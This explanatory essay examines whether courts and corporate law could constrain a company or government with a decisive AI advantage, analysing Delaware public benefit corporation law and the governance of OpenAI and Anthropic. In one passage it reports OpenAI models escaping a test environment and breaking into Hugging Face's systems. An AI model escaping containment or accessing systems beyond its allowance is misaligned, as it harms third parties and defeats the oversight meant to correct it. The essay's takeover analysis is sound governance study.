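# Whether courts and domestic law could constrain an actor with a decisive AI advantage

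## What it means for law to bind an actor with a decisive AI advantage

Domestic law is the set of rules that a country's own courts apply, including corporate charters, trusts and contracts as well as statutes and the constitution. People who study AI governance disagree about whether it could constrain a company or government that had pulled far ahead of everyone else in AI. Suppose a judge orders the leading developer to stop training its next model, or to pay the public a share of profits that it once promised. Today, a developer that objected would appeal, and if it lost it would almost certainly comply, because the police, its bank and its suppliers would all side with the court. A developer with a large enough lead might be able to defy the order even if they all did.

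The defendant could also be a national government. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. They list authoritarian power grabs among the failures the project would have to avoid. If a federal court ordered the executive branch to stop a power grab, US marshals would have to enforce the order, and they work for the executive branch.

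### Decisive advantage and three degrees of power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. An actor could escape its own country's law long before it met either definition, because it would have only one state to outmatch or win over. For questions about domestic law, an actor with a decisive AI advantage is therefore a company or government whose lead in AI is large enough that rivals, and perhaps its own state, could no longer overpower it.

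An actor's power can change how a lawsuit goes well before its advantage is decisive. It helps to distinguish market dominance, indispensability to the state, and the ability to defeat physical enforcement.

A company that dominates its market can outspend any opponent in court, but it has no police. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this distinction in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking other people's without serious repercussions. The discussion had started from a team with a budget of $1 billion. Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave that team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than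 the world's militaries. The starting point is now much higher. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that yearly rate, a firm would need to grow roughly 150-fold to reach the $10 trillion implied by Christiano's 10,000-fold rise. But the distinction between wealth and force doesn't depend on these numbers, because marshals can still enforce a court's orders against a very rich defendant.

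A company may also escape punishment because the government depends on it. If the armed forces, the tax office and the intelligence services all run on one company's systems, the officials who could punish that company would damage their own work by doing so. Patell and Guest note that the US government has already made awards for military AI, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers and sums of that size, the government is far from dependent on any one of them. Dependence would also give a government a reason to take a company over, as well as a reason to indulge it. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved in AI development as the technology gains strategic importance.

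An actor can defeat physical enforcement when officials with a valid court order can't enter its data centers, seize its chips, freeze its accounts or arrest its executives. No AI company can defeat enforcement this way now. A national government already can, more or less, on its own territory and without AI, because it commands the officials who would enforce the order. But the people who build a state's weapons don't automatically gain its power. Commenting on the claim that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs, KatjaGrace observed that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same.

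### Where legal duties come from and what a court can order

A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding legal document. It states the company's purpose and determines which shareholders elect the directors. (OpenAI's published statement of principles, the "OpenAI Charter", is a separate document.) Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to those they serve. In an ordinary company, that mostly means the shareholders. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose named in the charter.

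A charitable trust is property legally dedicated to a public purpose, and its holders may not use it for anything else. A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. A statute binds everyone who falls within its terms until the legislature changes it. A constitution overrides statutes and is harder to amend, though the American one mostly restrains governments and restrains private companies much less.

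A court that finds a breach can order several remedies. Damages compensate the person harmed, while a fine punishes the defendant and goes to the state. An injunction orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. If the defendant disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt, which means fining it or jailing the individuals responsible until they comply. Dissolution, the most drastic remedy, ends a corporation's legal existence and is rare for a large solvent business.

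### OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the argument so far concerns two American companies, both of which wrote a public mission into their legal structure.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. But the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) lists this power among the provisions of the restructuring agreements, the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to the conversion. When the new structure began, however,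 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026, when OpenAI took a preliminary step toward selling shares to the public.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its charter purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its distinctive feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The LTBT holds a special share that lets it elect directors. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic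 promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trustees choose three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote, choose three more. The trustees also nominate the seventh, but they need the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The LTBT formally elects a majority of the board, but it will probably need the founders' agreement to fill the deciding seat. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion, and trading opened on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

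### Five things a legal constraint needs

Courts can stop a training run or force a payment only if a legal duty covers the conduct, a plaintiff has standing, evidence is available, the remedy arrives in time, and the actor obeys the judgment.

A legal duty can constrain an actor less than it appears to. A judge cannot halt a training run just because it seems reckless; a statute, charter term or contract has to forbid it. Broad duties also leave much to the defendant's judgment. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought that Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A duty can also change after the parties have agreed to it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) examines contract language that OpenAI apparently took to lock in the legal standards in force at signing, and concludes that a limit to "lawful purposes" refers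 to the law at the time of performance. If the customer is the government that makes the law, it can therefore loosen the limit by changing the law, without amending the contract.

Standing, the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim, is an obstacle here because both companies' missions are supposed to benefit humanity, and a member of the public usually cannot sue merely for being part of humanity. An attorney general often can sue. If the defendant is a government, sovereign immunity (the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent) can end the case at the outset. Plaintiffs must also sue in time. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued to undo its conversion to a for-profit business, but O'Brien reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late.

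An AI laboratory holds almost all the evidence of what happens inside it. A court can compel a private company to hand over documents, but only if the plaintiff knows enough to ask for them. Listing on a stock exchange helps a little. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Ortutay, expects much more information to come out of Anthropic now that investors can question it. Evidence about government projects is harder to obtain because the state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security, which can end a lawsuit regardless of its merits.

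Timing matters more in AI than in most commercial disputes, because damages awarded years later do not undo the training of a model. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the status quo until trial, but the plaintiff must show early on that the claim is likely to succeed. For some promises, an adequate remedy is hard to find no matter how quickly a court acts. The standard example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* identifies the lack of a satisfactory remedy for breach as a serious weakness of the proposal.

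A ruling then has to be obeyed, and judges have no troops to enforce it. When a company ignores an injunction, the plaintiff returns to court and asks for a finding of contempt. The judge imposes fines that grow by the day, and may eventually order marshals to arrest the people in charge. Long before that, other firms help enforce the order. A bank that receives a court order freezes the account, and a landlord or a power company will generally do as the judge directs. A developer that meant to defy a court would have to operate without these firms, or persuade them that defying the court was safer than defying the developer.

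The first four requirements are matters of law and procedure, so legislators can write a clearer duty, give more people standing, force disclosure or speed up hearings. Obedience depends on power, and no drafting can guarantee it. Power can also affect the earlier stages. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that if governments come to rely on AI agents to enforce the law, the companies that build those agents could direct them to enforce it selectively to suit their own business. The case against such a company might never begin, which would leave it with no judgment to disobey.

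### Why some expect law to hold and others expect it to fail

Much of the confidence in law comes from doubt that anyone will get strong enough to defeat enforcement. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions. But their argument is about rival states with nuclear weapons, so it applies less to a company facing its own country's police or a government facing its own courts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this doubt, the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over a large share of human work without overturning existing economic and political arrangements. On that view, courts would keep working,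 though defendants would be richer. Kolt adds that law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which also have superhuman capabilities, but calls its record with them mixed.

The companies' need for outside capital also helps the law constrain them. Anthropic has just raised about $81 billion, minus the part that went to selling shareholders, and an analyst quoted by O'Brien said that OpenAI has few other places to look for the enormous capital it needs. Companies raising money on this scale depend on exchanges, banks and investors that will not deal with a company that defies the law.

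Those who expect law to fail reply that this describes the present. A cost that looks heavy today may be trivial to an actor that AI has since made far richer, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They are writing about promises between states, but the same problem applies to fines. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times what it was a year before. A fixed penalty of $1 billion would have equaled over 70% of the company's revenue for that quarter in 2025, and about 6% in 2026. The problem is worst for fixed sums, because legislators can instead set penalties as a percentage of revenue, and an injunction requires or forbids an action rather than setting a sum to pay.

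Jan Leike's objection is harder to fix through better drafting. A clause written today on a small budget has to withstand a later search for loopholes, when trillions of dollars are at stake and different people may run the organization. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* calls this asymmetry the "legal offense/defense ratio" and cites the very low taxes that big internet companies pay. Market dominance would be enough for an actor to escape in this way, without breaking the law or defying a judge.

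The most pessimistic view, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, is that once AI systems do most AI research themselves, even a small lead will compound until nobody can catch up. They warn that any group in control of a superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape political checks and balances. Nearly everyone can agree that an American court could stop a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic this year if it had legal grounds, but people disagree about how long that will stay true. If the dominance doctrine is right, a company could go from leading its market to being beyond coercion in less time than a contested lawsuit takes to reach judgment.

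## Corporate charters and the duties of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so Delaware law determines how far the missions in their charters bind their directors. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* has only eight sections, §§ 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. A PBC follows the same rules as an ordinary company on everything those sections don't cover.

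### What the statute requires of directors

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its heading must identify the company as a PBC (§ 362). The benefit can be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on any group of people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Artistic, religious and scientific effects all count, so an AI company could meet the requirement without mentioning safety. Anthropic's charter does commit it to developing AI responsibly. OpenAI Group shares its nonprofit parent's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

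Section 365(a) requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the corporation's conduct, and the public benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A board that favored shareholders in nearly every decision could still claim to have balanced all three.

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If Anthropic's directors neglected the long-term benefit of humanity, no member of the public could sue them for it. Someone injured by a model might have a claim under ordinary injury law, but that claim would not depend on the mission. Second, the subsection creates a safe harbor for balancing decisions. Directors are treated as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves, had no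 personal stake in the outcome, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company (§ 365(c)). A director whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares could therefore qualify as disinterested in a decision where the mission conflicts with the share price.

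Directors also have little of their own money at risk. A Delaware company may put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. A failure to balance doesn't count as either unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. So a shareholder who proved that the board had ignored the mission would usually have to seek an injunction instead of damages. An AI company that wanted its directors to face more risk could put a stricter rule in its charter.

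The statute's reporting rule is mild too. At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders an assessment of how well it has promoted the public benefit (§ 366). The board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company need not publish the assessment or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they own enough stock on the day they file (§ 367). They need at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, stock with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the threshold. Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf (Open Casebook).

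For a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is the lower figure. At the offer price of $83, that buys about 24,000 of Anthropic's Nasdaq-listed shares, or roughly one in every 40,000 that the company and its early holders sold in the offering. A pension fund or a few wealthy activists could easily afford that, but they would have to buy early, because a shareholder bringing a derivative suit must generally have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision.

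An unlisted company is much harder to sue. If it is worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs must together own about $20 billion of its stock. At OpenAI's June 2026 value of $852 billion, they would need about $17 billion. Existing shareholders' stakes rise in value with the company, so its growth does not disqualify them, but almost nobody could afford to buy that much stock in order to sue.

Two of OpenAI's shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, clearly hold enough stock to sue. The Foundation's board overlaps almost completely with the company's, so its directors would in effect be suing themselves. Microsoft has invested $13.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and presumably wants a return on it. Any shareholder who sues to make directors give humanity more weight is asking the company to accept lower profits, so the shareholders with standing mostly have a financial reason not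 to sue.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such financial interest, but it probably couldn't sue under § 367. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's special stock has no economic rights, so it is hard to see what market value a court could give it. The trust can act more directly, however, by removing the directors it elects.

### The first court decision

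Delaware created the PBC in 2013. Its Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes, first ruled on the form in July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as the court's first on the balancing duty in a change of control. Either way, the courts have barely addressed the duty in thirteen years. This may be partly because there are few large PBCs to sue. Ortutay reports that not many are publicly traded, and that all of those, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic.

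The case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. According to *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), MPower urgently needed cash in early 2025 to comply with the terms of its loans. Two investment funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million more. In return, they could convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the most recent financing round, in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

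Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook, the judge, dismissed the case before it reached the evidence. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested but complained that they should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook reasoned that directors who must balance three interests must inform themselves about all three, so a complaint only about price was not enough to show that they hadn't. The plaintiffs later argued that the committee hadn't done any balancing, but they had left this out of their complaint and had never used their right to inspect the company's records. They also couldn't show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook treated that condition as a test for waste, which requires the company to have received essentially nothing in exchange, and MPower had received its cash.

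The dispute was about the dilution of shareholders' stakes, and nobody alleged that MPower had let down its students. Suppose instead that a shareholder sued Anthropic's directors for betraying the company's mission by approving a risky training run to keep up with a rival. To get past the safe harbor, the shareholder would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had failed to inform themselves about the risks to the public, or had made an indefensible decision. Cook suggested that courts might apply a tougher test, "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, when control of a company changes hands. Under that test, a judge might ask whether the way the directors balanced the competing interests fell outside the range of reasonableness, but still could not simply substitute a different balance.

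A shareholder who won would therefore have proved that the directors weighed the three interests badly or not at all, but the court would not have decided whether the training run was good for humanity. The court might block the run, though the directors could often reconsider, record their reasons properly and approve it again. The law firm Reed Smith already recommends that PBC boards keep a clear record of how they weighed all three interests.

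The MPower case was also slow. The shareholders sued in August 2025, the court refused that month to speed the case up, and the dismissal came almost a year later.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

In May 2025, while OpenAI was planning its conversion, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and AI policy advocates, warned that an ordinary PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the charter changed their duties. The charter that OpenAI Group adopted that October changes them for safety and security issues alone. On those issues, the board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns or any other interest. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the agreements that secured the clause, includes this requirement. It describes the clause as consistent with § 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which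 puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter provides otherwise.

Suppose OpenAI's board is deciding whether to delay a model by two months for more testing. Directors of an ordinary PBC could consider shareholders' lost profits as a reason against the delay, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. A breach should also be easier to spot at OpenAI, because a memo weighing the risk to the public against shareholder returns would be evidence of one. At an ordinary PBC, the same memo would help directors prove that they had balanced the two interests.

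The clause may also avoid some of the statute's limits on lawsuits. The safe harbor covers decisions that involve the balancing requirement, and the ownership threshold in § 367 applies to suits that enforce that requirement. A shareholder could argue that the mission-only clause replaces balancing on safety issues, so neither limit applies. If a court agreed, a much smaller shareholder might be able to sue, and the directors would have less protection. This argument is untested, and it wouldn't help members of the public, because the directors would still owe them no duty under the statute.

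Although shareholders' returns would not count for their own sake, directors could still consider the company's need for money as it affects the mission. In an ordinary company, directors may consider workers or customers only so far as doing so eventually benefits shareholders. An OpenAI director could reverse that reasoning and argue that the mission requires staying at the frontier, that this takes enormous amounts of capital, and that a delay would scare investors off.

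The nonprofit has a similar financial incentive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and warns that this could bias its safety decisions toward speed. The mission is also open to interpretation, and OpenAI has described it differently over time. Fortune reports that the company changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times over nine years, and that the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety. Those filings don't alter the charter.

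It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security issues". The clause explicitly covers every decision of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board that can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The SSC oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, but it is less clear whether it can stop a training run. The details are in a board resolution from September 2024 that OpenAI had not published two years later. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The campaign regrets that the clause doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

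An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the scope matters. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that the test did not have to stop. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing on July 7. Continuing the test looks like a safety and security decision in the ordinary sense. But the clause applies to directors, and it isn't publicly known whether any director took part in the decision or whether the SSC knew of the earlier failures. If employees make such choices without telling the board, the strictest duty in OpenAI's charter may never apply.

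### Protection for directors who choose the mission

Defenders of the PBC can reply that its value lies mainly in protecting directors who put the mission first from shareholders who would otherwise sue them. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Ortutay quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that the offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square.

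The MPower ruling strengthens this reply. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price, because such a duty would conflict with the balancing requirement. If a reckless rival offered twice the market price for Anthropic, the board could reject the offer on the ground that the buyer would endanger the public. The protection matters less for everyday decisions, such as delaying a product, because courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who can connect a decision to the company's long-term value.

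Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the public benefit corporation form gives directors too much freedom. They object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profits, then let "self-appointed" individuals decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. They write on behalf of investors, but their objection supports the claim that the form can shield a board that chooses restraint.

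The same legal protection covers boards that choose something else. MPower's directors used it to defend a deal that let two funds appoint seven directors and veto the hiring and firing of managers. In lecture slides on corporate law and AI, Gadinis (2026) writes that the corporate form confers discretion "without directing its exercise". Except on matters covered by OpenAI's mission-only clause, a board that kept good minutes would have much the same protection whether it decided to race for a decisive lead or to slow down.

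## How mission protections can be amended or overridden

Because the law leaves directors so much discretion, a company's mission depends heavily on who picks the directors and who can change the charter. In Delaware, the board and then shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve an ordinary charter amendment. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can drop its public benefit in the same way. Delaware required a two-thirds vote for this until legislators abolished the requirement in 2020. Benefit status can be short-lived in other states too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

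Anthropic and OpenAI protect their missions more strongly by giving a separate body a special class of stock with the power to choose directors. Other shareholders can't easily vote that power away, because § 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law gives the holders of a class their own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change the class's powers. A merger can sometimes get around this rule by replacing the old charter with a new one, and the class then has a veto only if the old charter provides for it. The body that holds the special stock can also agree to give up its power, or fail to use it.

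### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. It expected most changes to be made with the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. The trust's designers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the need for commitment would increase as the company's technology became more powerful.

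According to Longterm Wiki's entry on the trust (2026), stockholders could use the failsafe in two ways until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The other involved majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, and may have been easier because majorities of two groups can fall well short of 75% of the whole.

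By September 2026, Anthropic's charter contained no way to override the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. It concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice did not let the trust veto a transfer, but it could give the trustees time to replace the directors who planned it.

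### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic changed its structure again for the share offering. Its registration statement describes five classes of stock, labeled A, E, F, N and T.

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same financial rights but almost no votes, and Anthropic's business partners hold most of them. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, all Class N. Together, the two companies therefore own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in its general votes.

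Class F is a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has no financial value, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that they would keep this vote after doing so.

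If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favor a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes favor the merger, 70% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the merger passes. A split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the Class A shareholders. The founders would still have some influence, because they hold about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

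The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This slows a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

Class T is also a single share with no expiration date, and the trust uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. If executives refused to recognize a director the trust had elected, the trust could probably ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds office under § 225 of the corporation law. The trust would not need the large financial stake required to sue over the balancing duty.

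Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and disappear if the holder joins a rival. The registration statement's cover says Class E votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, said employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

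### Who can now change Anthropic's structure

An ordinary charter amendment, such as one that reworded Anthropic's public benefit, would first need the board's approval. The founders' share can elect three of the seven directors, who would need only one of the trust's four directors to join them for a majority. The trustees could remove that director if they found out in time. Once the board approved the amendment, the founders' share could carry the shareholder vote alone, unless the charter required more than a simple majority, as it may well do for the most important provisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

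The trust's share has no expiration date, but KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it will go away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says that Class E votes on "specified protections", which fits that reading. An employee vote would also make sense as a replacement for the old failsafe, because the founders can now outvote all other shareholders on general matters and could overrule the trustees on their own in a simple stockholder vote.

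But these descriptions leave out how large the majority must be, which powers it could change, and whether the trustees would have to consent. Those terms belong in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit in October 2026. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the summaries do not establish it.

### OpenAI's Class N shares and the end of the profit cap

The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI Group also rests on special stock, called Class N. Unlike Anthropic's Class N, this stock carries decisive votes. It lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director, and certain major changes to the company need the Foundation's consent. Investors can't remove the charter's mission-only clause on safety over the Foundation's objection, because the company's board would have to propose the amendment and the Foundation could replace that board.

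Key protections last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and its board can choose to give up those shares. The Foundation's duties as a charity limit what the board may do, and the board must notify the attorneys general of some changes, but it has no shareholders above it and no outside group votes on its decisions.

A mission protection can be removed with the agreement of the body meant to protect it, as OpenAI's profit cap was. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace this arrangement with ordinary stock, and it did so in the October 2025 conversion. The nonprofit's board gave up the nonprofit's claim to returns above the cap in exchange for a 26% stake and a right to more shares if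 the company's value rose enough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the cap had made sense when a single dominant AI effort seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. The argument is reasonable if competition lasts, but removing the cap took away a protection designed for the case in which it doesn't. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had ended up far ahead of everyone else, since only then would investors' returns have been likely to go far beyond 100-fold.

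The table lists the people whose agreement would remove each protection.

| Protection | Whose agreement removes it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary PBC's public benefit | The board and shareholders with a majority of the votes |
| Anthropic's public benefit | At least four of seven directors and, in practice, the founders; the charter may require more |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 design | The trustees with the board or other stockholders, or a large supermajority of stockholders without the trustees |
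| Anthropic's trust, since the offering | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's unconfirmed reading |
| The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors | The Foundation's own board, within its duties as a charity |
| OpenAI's mission-only clause on safety | The company's board, with the Foundation's agreement |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit's board and the company's investors agreed to remove it in 2025 |

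### Override without an amendment

A body can keep all its legal powers and still be unable to use them. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full authority to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nobody had amended the charter or asked a court to intervene. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so it is unclear whether staff would have revolted against a board that acted on a documented danger.

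OpenAI's board was weak in practice because the company would have been worth very little without its researchers, and the ability to pursue its mission would have gone with them to Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they removed directors who supported a popular chief executive.

Trustees can also weaken a trust by not acting. A director elected by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the trustees had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, so the trust had no majority on the board even though it still had the right to elect one. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

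The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is another weakness. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement with the attorneys general is stronger than earlier proposals, but worries that directors who serve on both boards will be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The two can investigate and object, but they can't outvote the directors who sit on both boards.

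In OpenAI's everyday process, management also makes the first decision. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can stop the release, but only if it learns enough about the risks in time. Anthropic's trustees are further from such decisions. Popular AI notes that, under the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

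Contracts can narrow a board's choices too. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Directors who paused a profitable model would still have to pay. Some of Google's financing also depends on revenue targets, according to Rijo, so Anthropic could lose funding during a long pause, when it would already have less income. Anthropic could afford a short delay, since the offering and a private share sale raised about $117 billion. Zinner adds that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

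### The case for override clauses

A protection that nobody can remove is dangerous if the people who control it make mistakes. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. If those trustees came to believe something foolish, or served an outside interest, an unamendable trust would leave everyone else with very few ways to respond.

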